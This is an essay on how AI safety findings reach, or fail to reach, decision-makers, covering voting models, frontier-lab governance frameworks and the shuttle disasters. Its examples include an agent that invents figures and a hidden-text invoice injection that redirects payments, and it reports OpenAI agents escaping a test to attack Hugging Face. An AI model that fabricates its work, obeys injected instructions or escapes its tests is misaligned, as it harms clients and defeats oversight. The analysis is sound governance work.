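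If three officials must all approve a launch, any one of them can stop it, which makes launches safer. But if all three must also approve a warning before anyone else sees it, any one of them can suppress it, and an unsafe launch becomes more likely. Sah and Stiglitz point out that, if coordination costs nothing, an organisation that accepts a project when any unit approves it behaves exactly like one that rejects a project only when every unit vetoes it.

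This is easy to overlook because both rules require three signatures. Suppose the invented company requires three executives to approve the accounting agent's release, and each would refuse if he saw that the agent made up figures in 39 of 60 tasks. The company also requires three managers to approve any safety finding before the executives receive it. If the managers are as good as the reviewers in the table, the finding reaches the executives 51% of the time. The other 49% of the time, the executives can still veto the release, but they don't see the finding that would give them a reason to.

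### How reviewers respond to the rule

The table assumes that a reviewer applies the same standard under every rule. Sah and Stiglitz show that a sensible reviewer often would not. In a hierarchy she can be more lenient, because someone else has already checked what she sees or will check what she approves. In a polyarchy she should be stricter, because nobody will recheck what she approves, and other reviewers have already rejected some of what she sees.

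The effect is large with the figures above. Suppose half of all findings are sound, the two errors are equally bad, and all three reviewers must approve. The third reviewer doubts a finding. Her vote matters only if both colleagues have approved it, which happens with 64% of sound findings and 4% of unsound ones, so the odds are 16 to 1 that it is sound. Her doubt is four times as likely to arise with an unsound finding as with a sound one, which cuts the odds to 4 to 1. She should therefore still approve. But if her colleagues reason the same way, their approval is weaker evidence than she thinks, and the chance that all three approve an unsound finding is higher than the 0.008 in the table.

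The opposite happens when any one reviewer may release a finding. If a reviewer wants to release it, her decision matters only if the other two would refuse. Their refusals would put the odds in favour of release at 1 to 16, and her own favourable opinion raises them only to 1 to 4, so she should hold back. By reasoning this way, reviewers partly offset both rules, so the rules differ less in practice than the table suggests.

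Sah and Stiglitz (1988) found conditions under which reviewers would not shift their standards. Reviewers who pass 80% of sound findings and 20% of unsound ones meet those conditions. But in their proof they compare voting in line with one's evidence only to voting against it. They do not consider a reviewer who approves regardless of her evidence, as the doubtful third reviewer does here.

Delay is a separate problem. If three managers review a finding one after another and each takes two weeks, it reaches the executives after six weeks, which at the invented company is launch day. The company would launch by default, so a reviewer who only wants more time is in effect allowing the launch. A committee whose members all read the finding at once needs two weeks, but uses three people's time on every finding. If reviewers work in sequence and any one of them can release a finding, a sound one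 needs only 1.24 reviews on average, because the first reviewer usually approves it.

The structure also affects what people submit. Sah and Stiglitz note that a hierarchy would have to offer inventors larger rewards to get the same effort, because it accepts fewer of their projects. The table counts only submitted findings, so it understates the harm from a strict rule.

### A biased gatekeeper and an appeal

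Sah and Stiglitz assume that people in an organisation want the same thing and differ only in what they can see. A head of research with a launch to protect does not fit this assumption. She might, for example, pass only 30% of sound findings.

Suppose a reviewer with a reason to say no approves 30% of sound findings, while her two fair colleagues each approve 80%. The voting rule determines how much damage she does. If all three must agree, only 19% of sound findings get through (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8). If a majority decides, 74% do, and if any one of them can release a finding, 97% do. Requiring unanimity gives the most power to whoever has a reason to say no, although it looks like the most careful of the three rules.

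A company may prefer to leave her in place and add an appeal. If the appeal reviewer is independent and passes 80% of the sound findings that reach him, the share of sound findings published rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, slightly better than one fair reviewer working alone. But suppose he copies her refusal half the time, perhaps because she influences his promotion or because he reads her reasons before he reads the finding. The share is then only 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58.

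Adding more reviewers of the same kind may not fix this. If three appeal reviewers each copy the gatekeeper half the time, but on different findings, the total reaches about 0.85, roughly the same as with one independent reviewer. If they all copy her on the same findings, the total can't exceed 0.65, even with a hundred reviewers. The second case seems more realistic, since people are most likely to defer on the findings their boss cares about most. Similarly, if two members of a committee follow the third, every rule in the table gives 0.8 and 0.2, the same figures as for one reviewer.

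A reader commenting on the online forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives a religious example of how a headcount can mislead. If 90% of a population take their opinion on some topic from one guru, their majority reflects only one opinion. The other 10%, who follow many different gurus and still agree with one another, may be better evidence.

Independence therefore matters more than headcount, although it is harder to show on an organisation chart. The gatekeeper should not control the appeal reviewer's budget or career. The reviewer should also read the finding and its logs before he learns why the gatekeeper refused it. Her refusal is useful information if she is fair, but he cannot yet know whether she is, and an unfair refusal would mislead him.

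Allowing appeals also lets more unsound findings through. If the biased gatekeeper passes 5% of unsound findings and an independent appeal reviewer passes 20% of the rest, 24% get through in total. That rate is tolerable for reports to the board but would be far too high for publishing dangerous instructions.

### The case for one gate

There is a serious argument for letting a single office decide what leaves the company. It has four premises:

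1. Some findings would cause harm if they became public.
2. If many people can each publish, the one who most underestimates the harm will act first.
3. Confidentiality and accuracy need an owner.
4. One person who answers for the decision is better than a crowd in which nobody does.

All four are at least partly true. What they support is narrower than control over every finding.

Even critics of secrecy accept that some findings are hazardous to publish because they would help attackers. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a less obvious hazard. Models learn from public text, so published research on how AI systems misbehave might make later systems more likely to do so. The essay leaves open whether that risk outweighs the benefits of publishing.

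The danger usually lies in one part of a finding. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records support for sharing general insights widely while reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a disclosure ladder with four levels and a procedure for settling disputes about hazardous information. Under proposals like these, an organisation can restrict the details that would help someone cause harm without also restricting the finding's conclusion or the fact that it exists, whereas a single gate treats all three alike.

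Charnock and colleagues describe a possible clause in agreements with outside evaluators that would let the developer block publication of the findings but require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the work. The public would then know that an evaluation had taken place, but the developer would still decide whether the findings were published.

Occasionally the conclusion is itself dangerous, so removing the technical details would not make the finding safe to publish. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, and realised that a chain reaction could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. A company may be justified in keeping a conclusion like this from the public for a long time, but not from the directors who must decide what to build, since they can be bound to secrecy like anyone else in the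 company.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is the source of Rotblat's case and the standard statement of the second premise. Each of several people can take some action alone, and each will do so if she judges it good for everyone. Whether the action happens therefore depends on the most optimistic person, and a harmful action can go ahead even if nobody is selfish or careless. If each person independently has a probability p of wrongly thinking a harmful action beneficial, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When each person errs 5% of the time, that chance is 23% with five people and 64% with twenty.

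One historical example from Bostrom and colleagues is *The Progressive*, an American magazine. In the late 1970s, when only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, its staff worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether the decision was a mistake, but it shows that everyone else's restraint counts for little once one group decides to publish.

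This is a strong argument against letting anyone publish anything, but a much weaker one for a single gatekeeper. If the same five people vote and the majority decides, the chance of a harmful release falls to about 0.1%, provided their errors are independent, compared with 5% for an equally reliable single gatekeeper. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar comparison with a deliberately silly rule, under which the tallest person decides. The rule removes the unilateralist's curse but doesn't protect against the tallest person's biases, and in their model a majority vote does better.

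Bostrom and colleagues note that the mathematics of the unilateralist's curse is the same when any one person can block a good plan, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can with a veto. If five managers must all approve a sound finding and each independently objects in error 5% of the time, they will block about 23% of sound findings. The curse is therefore as much a reason to worry about requiring several approvals as about letting anyone publish.

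The model's assumption that people act for the common good also matters. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of Ellsberg's coworkers with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that one possible answer is to let people outside the group vote as well. That seems right for safety findings too, because the employees who know about a finding may own shares in the company it embarrasses.

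They also concede that if other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the curse may have pushed the world closer to the right amount of independent action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession, listing conformity, loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters, and the loss of funding or promotion. These pressures are plausible inside a company, since the manager who dislikes a finding may also decide its author's pay. But they are less reassuring when one confident employee could give attackers a working method in a single post. The essay itself makes an exception for areas that warrant particular caution, such as weapons technology.

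Armstrong thinks existing institutions often keep the curse under control, and that it matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three groups. So the second premise applies to AI companies, but mostly to hazardous details that can't be retracted once published.

Somebody must be responsible for a finding's accuracy and confidentiality, which includes removing clients' names from the logs and checking that 39 out of 60 is 65%. In AI safety, that person may be the only one who checks the finding. Navaie coded ten papers on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems' aims and behaviour acceptable to people, and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. This was a pilot with one coder, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, which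 would still be low.

The person responsible for a report's accuracy does not need a veto over it. She can correct the arithmetic, remove the names, write "I think the agent misread an empty folder" at the top and send the report on, so that readers get both the finding and the objection. She needs the power to stop a report only where sending it would break a duty of confidentiality, and even then she can usually send a version without the protected material.

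**Accountability.** The fourth premise holds for committees. Sah and Stiglitz observe that the more important a decision is, the more people have to approve it and the less each of them matters. They suggest this may be why even people in important positions feel powerless. A committee of nine can fail to publish a finding without any member feeling responsible for stopping it.

A named gatekeeper is accountable only if other people can see her decisions, including which findings she blocks. People may also blame her for publishing a mistake but never for withholding a warning, which gives her a reason to withhold. Legal liability can have a similar effect on a whole company. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warned that without legal protection for those who disclose, organisations may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks.

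The fourth premise therefore supports naming one person to decide and keeping a record of her refusals that the board can read. The safety officer described earlier meets that standard, because each of her refusals goes to the board with the finding attached.

### Two findings at the same gate

The difference is easiest to see with two findings that reach the head of research on the same morning.

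The first finding shows how to misuse the accounting agent. An engineer has discovered that a line of hidden text in an invoice can make the agent send a client's money to a stranger's account, and it worked in 22 of 30 attempts. If he could publish alone, he might post the exact text, believing that openness would get the flaw fixed sooner, and thieves could copy it that afternoon. All four premises apply here, and they correctly imply that he should not be able to publish alone.

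However, if the head of research controls everything about the finding, she can hide the problem from the people at the release meeting as well as keep the text from thieves. The company can prevent this by handling the exact text and the conclusion separately. Only the engineers who must repair the agent receive the exact text. The executives and the board learn the same day that hidden text in an invoice can redirect payments, and did so in 22 of 30 attempts. If customers already have the agent, the company tells them to have a person approve every payment.

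What to tell the wider public is less clear. Publishing even the conclusion would help a thief a little by showing him where to look. A short delay with an end date seems reasonable while the engineers work on a repair. Several independent reviewers could decide on the delay by majority vote, since publishing too early or too late would be harmful.

The second finding is that the agent made up figures in 39 of 60 impossible tasks. This embarrasses the company, but it is hard to see what a criminal could do with it. Anyone who claims it is hazardous should be able to point to the dangerous sentence. If there is no such sentence, the first premise does not apply and the second is much weaker, because the worst an overconfident employee could do is publish a wrong number that the company then has to correct.

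The third premise is still partly right. Writing in a headline that the agent "lies 65% of the time" would mislead readers who did not know that the engineer had made every task impossible. An accuracy reviewer should insist that the report explain this, and the company is entitled to publish its own reading of the logs alongside it. Both can do so without the power to block the finding.

Findings are often both hazardous and embarrassing. The invoice attack would hurt the launch as well as the clients, so a gatekeeper who fears for the launch can truthfully say that publication would help thieves. Outsiders could not tell which reason motivated her, but colleagues can check each reason separately. The risk of helping thieves explains why she withheld the hidden text, but not why nobody told the release meeting that the agent could be robbed.

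She could still call "22 of 30" a hazardous detail. The same dispute can arise over an outside evaluator's report if the company has a right to redact it. Someone has to separate the hazardous details from the conclusion, and that person can withhold embarrassing facts by labelling them hazardous. An appeal needs a reviewer who can read the whole finding, including the hazardous details, and who does not owe their job to whoever made the decision.

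## Who decides inside frontier AI companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the executive who makes the final decision on releasing a new model also appoint the group that judges whether the model is too dangerous to release. The framework covers AI capabilities that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It focuses on help with biological and chemical weapons, on cyberattacks, and on AI that speeds up AI research.

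### OpenAI

Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to read them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold called High or a more serious one called Critical, or decides that it needs more evidence first. If the model has crossed either threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the protections around it, and the group judges whether those reduce the risk enough.

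The group then makes a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone he designates. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation and makes the final decision on release, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse them.

On paper, the advisory group holds much of the evaluation authority and the chief executive decides on deployment. The group also approves the descriptions of possible harm behind the tests and settles doubts about whether the framework covers a given model. But Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, picks the chair and pays for the work. The chair makes the group's final decisions, so enlarging the group would not increase the number of people who must agree. Leadership can also decide without the group,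 which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. This prevents the group from blocking a launch by delaying, but it also allows a launch to go ahead before the group has reviewed the evidence and responded.

In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) gave the board committee authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. However, Leadership can reject the group's advice, and nothing in the framework requires it to tell the committee. OpenAI does promise to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so a director who knew to ask could find the disagreement.

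Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI also promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. The framework allows the company to redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property, but doesn't specify who decides what to redact. Because the promise applies only to releases, OpenAI could withhold a dangerous result about a model it never releases without breaking the promise.

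The framework leaves out a lot, as the hypothetical accounting agent shows. The agent's made-up figures would harm the accountants' clients, but they wouldn't cause anything close to thousands of deaths, and they don't involve a weapon, a cyberattack or a research breakthrough. One of the framework's lower-tier "research categories" includes deception that undermines safeguards, but false accounts fit it poorly. So the finding might never reach the advisory group, and whoever runs the product would decide what to do with it.

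OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and the loss of human control over a model. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in the United States and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible in Europe, where the Irish company's board oversees the risks. The document refers to the 2025 framework for details of who approves a deployment, so it adds a second board without changing the chief executive's role. Seven offices, including the advisory group and the general counsel, may propose changes to the document, and the legal department runs the process. The two boards receive material changes "for oversight", which is weaker than approving them.

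OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework still seems to be the best public guide to who decides there, though the company's technical practice has changed a great deal since. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. Two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. At the end of September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company's news page, *Safety*, shows no new Preparedness Framework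 between 7 October and 9 November.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require two people to decide whether a model needed stronger protections and whether to proceed. Under version 2.2, of May 2025, staff tested the model and wrote a capability report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was responsible for making sure the company followed the policy, then made both decisions. The officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions, which on a plain reading gave the officer a veto.

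If the two of them chose to go ahead, they first had to send their decision, the report and any feedback from inside and outside the company to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. This rule is stronger than OpenAI's because the directors got the evidence without having to ask for it, though they still got only what somebody had put into the report.

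Staff received summaries of the reports and could anonymously tell the officer if they thought the company was breaking the policy. They could take complaints about the officer to board members instead. This let staff bypass the officer, but only in narrow circumstances, because an engineer can have a worrying test result when nobody has broken a rule.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan could understand a technical warning without help, and few people would find it easier to get the chief executive's attention. Like the chief executive, he also had a founder's interest in the company's success. Requiring both signatures therefore protected the policy better against one person's carelessness than against that shared interest.

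Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause when it had no significant lead over a competitor. This changes who holds power even if every job title stays the same. A fixed pledge ties the chief executive's hands once the tests come back badly. A pledge that depends on the size of Anthropic's lead gives real authority to whoever estimates the lead, and that person can be wrong or hopeful. (Version 3.0 may also have changed the officer's and the Trust's duties, so the two-signature arrangement should not be taken as the present one.)

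OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company lower its required safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether each one is met.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

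Google DeepMind relies on councils. Its Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, and sets alert thresholds below them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff draw up a response plan. Under the February 2025 version, a suitable corporate body reviews and approves the plan. The framework's examples are the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model reaches a critical capability level, the company can release it generally only after such a body finds the safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large deployments inside Google.

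This gives the councils more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, because they approve rather than recommend. It is less clear who could overrule them. The framework does not specify which council acts when, how it votes, or what happens if two of them disagree, and it gives Alphabet's board no part in the decision. Senior staff lead the two DeepMind councils. The company has said that its chief operating officer co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council and that Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council. DeepMind has no outside body like Anthropic's Trust. Its founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

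A council's approval is also only as reliable as the argument it reviews. The external review described earlier found important gaps in one of DeepMind's safety cases. A council could approve such a document without suppressing anything, and executives who relied on the approval would still be about as badly informed as if it had suppressed findings.

Under Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, research and product teams assess the remaining risk, with other reviewers as needed. A leadership team then asks for more tests, requires more protection or approves the release. The framework doesn't describe a way to appeal that team's decision. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes, so Meta's board could hardly force a decision on him for long.

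xAI, Elon Musk's company, assigns risks to individual owners in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Naming an owner helps with accountability. It leaves open what happens when the owner wants to delay a launch and Musk does not.

The table applies the three tests of single-point control to the path a finding about severe risk takes to the board. Each company may have general complaint channels that its framework leaves out.

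| Company and policy | Can one person or office stop the finding? | Is there a bypass? | Would anyone else learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, if whoever compiles the Capabilities Report omits it | Staff can report breaches of the framework, and the board committee can demand reports | Perhaps; staff can request a summary, but it may omit the same thing |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced in 2026) | Yes, by omission; a finding in the report had to go to the board before the company proceeded | Anonymous report of a policy breach | Board and Trust received the report, and staff received summaries |
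| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Unclear; a council approves plans and safety cases | None described | Not stated |
| Meta, 2025 | Unclear; a leadership team decides on release | None described | Not stated |
| xAI, 2025 | Unclear; each risk has an owner | Unclear | Unclear |

None of these companies' own rules clearly give a single gatekeeper control over safety findings. For three of the companies, that is mostly because the rules have too little detail to tell. OpenAI and Anthropic explained much more, and the weak point at both is early, when somebody decides what goes into the report. That person may be quite junior and may leave out a result because it looked like a bug.

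### Two warnings that reached OpenAI's executives

A written rule also can't show whether anyone follows it, or whether the people it mentions are still there. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 names OpenAI's Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes. By August, the Financial Times had reported that the company disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The policy's wording would be the same whether a reorganisation merely moved the same people within the company or scattered the expertise the policy depends on.

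The best-documented case is in a New York Times report of September 2026, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman. It reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the full article, which DT Next republished, executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

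Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. He said it continues to improve its security practices but recognises "a need to move faster", and that it had slowed some development. His reply as printed doesn't deny the exchange. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its coverage with some care, but its reporters saw the messages, so they didn't have to rely on the employees' memory.

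The executives read the employees' warning and gave a reason for rejecting it, so the headline is not strictly correct that the employees were ignored. The engineers' warning reached the people in charge without being blocked by a gatekeeper. A bypass would not have helped, because it would have led to the same executives. The engineers needed somebody above those executives to have the warning too.

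This makes the case quite different from the account that Meta's former researchers gave of lawyers altering and blocking studies. A decision-maker can honestly say that nobody told her about a blocked warning, but if she receives a warning and rejects it, she is responsible for the decision and others can ask whether her reason was good enough. The tight schedule was a poor reason to reject this warning because it made acting harder but had no bearing on how likely the models were to escape.

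Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI adopted after the attack increases the computing needed for a training run by roughly 20%. An executive who gets dozens of worried emails a month can't add that much computing in response to each one. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not running monitoring on it. That is compatible with the employees' story, since executives may have read the warning, thought the models too weak to cause trouble and decided that the schedule mattered more.

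The article doesn't mention whether the Safety and Security Committee heard of the emails. If the committee did not, the warning reached the executives but not the board.

The people who rejected the warning may not be the ones the framework would suggest. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. The advisory group's main job is to review models before deployment. Managers routinely make choices such as whether to monitor a test in the spring, and they may have made dozens of them by the time the formal review begins.

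A warning can also stall. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security, told the Times that his team used OpenAI's official reporting programme to report a flaw that exposed users' private chats. The report languished there and reached the right engineers only after Wardle contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw, and Wardle said that the people he contacted were responsive. Nobody seems to have wanted to suppress his finding, but the official route worked less well than personal contacts, which researchers without friends at OpenAI can't use.

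### What insiders told Axios

By November the dispute had moved from how to test models to whether to release them at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources for Axios. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees with direct knowledge said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

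Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied that its staff disagree. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson, who also argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

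One proposal in the debate is to keep the most capable models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse, but OpenAI's publication promise depends on a model being released, so it would not apply to models kept inside. Outsiders would then learn least about the models with the most alarming test results, unless a law or a new promise covered unreleased models.

The report is good evidence that serious disagreement exists, but much weaker evidence of how common it is. Two dozen sources, though a lot for a news story, are very few for two large companies, and some were outside both. Readers can't tell how many came from each company, how senior they were, or whether several were describing the same meeting. People who are frightened, or angry with their employer, are also more likely to call a reporter than those who think the process works. Still, staff who risk their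 jobs by talking have an obvious reason to stay anonymous, and waiting for named sources would mean hearing almost nothing.

The disagreement Mills describes is also mostly about a decision. Nothing in Mills's account shows that executives at either company hid test results from staff, and Anthropic's own alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". People who know the same facts can still disagree about how much risk to accept. In that case, sharing findings more widely would not settle whose judgement should prevail.

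### Who should have the last word

A person with final authority over release needs to know about a warning, be willing to act on it, and have the power to stop the launch. Strength in one of these can't make up for weakness in another, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a chief executive hears of 90% of sound warnings and can always stop a launch, but is willing to do so only 30% of the time because so much depends on the launch date. Then 27% of sound warnings stop a launch (0.9 × 0.3 × 1). A far more independent board committee might be willing 80% of the time and succeed in 90% of its attempts, but hear of only 30% of sound warnings. Then about 22% of sound warnings stop a launch (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9), which is no better than under the chief executive.

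Automatically sending every rejected warning to the committee might raise the share it hears of to 90%. The committee would then stop a launch in 65% of cases, without any change to its directors or powers. These figures are made up, and the three factors affect one another in practice. Still, information is probably the easiest of the three to improve, because it requires a rule about who receives an email, while making the committee more independent may require a new board.

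The **chief executive** has the most power and can get any fact she asks for. She can also weigh a safety warning against the company's other needs, which someone has to do. But her reputation and often her fortune depend on the launch. Staff know this and may soften what they tell her.

**A safety officer** knows the evidence best. An officer who can only advise may lose every argument that matters, but if the officer has a veto, the chief executive has a strong reason to choose that person carefully. The most useful power may be temporary, such as stopping a launch for two weeks while the board reads the finding. An officer is more likely to use a small power than one that would end her career, and a false alarm would delay the launch by two weeks.

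An internal committee brings together people with different knowledge and can catch one person's mistake. But OpenAI's chief executive appoints its advisory group, and senior staff lead DeepMind's councils, so both are better seen as good sources of advice than as checks on the people above them.

OpenAI's board committee on safety has become more independent since it began. Chief executive Sam Altman sat on it at first but left in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, Kolter may attend the for-profit company's board meetings and see the safety information that board receives. This access matters because part-time directors depend on executives for nearly everything they know about the company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of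 ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The chair of OpenAI's board replied that an outside review had found that concerns about product safety did not lead to the board's decision to dismiss Altman in 2023.

Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, so they are probably the most independent of the candidates. They are also the furthest from the evidence, and choosing directors is a slow way to influence a launch six weeks away. The Trust therefore seems better suited to choosing the people who decide than to making decisions itself. As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The company has since gone public, as Mills notes, so its shareholders now include people who may never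 have heard of the Trust.

The best arrangement is probably for the chief executive to make ordinary release decisions, for a safety officer to have the power to pause a release, and for a board committee to receive disputed findings automatically and make the final decision. This keeps ordinary release decisions close to the people who understand the product. It also means that an executive who rejects a warning to protect the schedule has to justify that to people with no stake in the launch.

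Even a well-informed board may hesitate to dismiss the chief executive, its largest power. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Although the directors had the formal authority to dismiss him, he returned within five days, and most of those who had removed him left the board. Delaying one release is a much smaller step, and a board could take it without making staff choose between the directors and their chief executive.

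## Formal procedures for recording and appealing a disagreement

A rule that sends every rejected warning to the board works only if someone writes the warning down and someone else is required to pass it on. A formal dissent procedure provides for this by recording the disagreement, having someone other than the person being challenged review it, and requiring a reasoned answer. NASA created its current procedure after losing two space shuttles, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run two such procedures for years.

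### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger's two booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. They feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the burning gas.

According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended in a teleconference that evening against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. More soot had leaked past a seal on that flight than on any other. But the evidence was thin. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for delay, admitted that he couldn't quantify his concern, and someone pointed out that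 a seal had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again but stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then said that the company had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that it recommended launch. A NASA manager asked whether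 anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

NASA approved launches at four ascending levels: contractors at Level IV, project managers such as Mulloy at Level III, the manager of the shuttle programme at Level II, and the head of human spaceflight at Level I. The objection stopped at Level III. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided against alerting Arnold Aldrich at Level II, although his deputy had advised him to. Shortly after the teleconference, Reinartz and Mulloy phoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but neither mentioned the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered it a Level III issue that had been resolved.

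Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into flight, killing all seven people on board. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. Officials have reason to say this after a disaster, but the commission also thought it "highly unlikely" that fully informed decision-makers would have launched.

Lund's testimony about why he changed his mind shows that a standard of proof nobody had announced decided the argument. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, the engineers were trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't.

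### Columbia and the independent technical authority

In January 2003 a piece of foam about two feet long broke off Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch. It hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour, according to a NASA case study (2013). Engineers could not tell from the launch film how much damage it had done, so they wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. In a passage of their report reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the official investigators counted three separate requests for pictures and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. One of the eight was an email that engineer Rodney Rocha sent four days into the flight, asking whether the crew had been directed to inspect the wing. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* records that nobody answered him.

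Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures. She did not learn that the engineers analysing the debris wanted them, and she ended the effort to get them. Rocha then drafted a much stronger email calling the decision close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later explained that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. According to Furniss, Harold Gehman, who led the investigation, testified that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome.

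The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised the shuttle programme's safety staff for staying silent about the long history of foam strikes. It also noted that the engineers, as at Thiokol, had had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. It recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to own the technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Mulloy, by contrast, had waived a restriction on flying with the O-ring problem before six flights in a row, without anyone at Levels I and II knowing.

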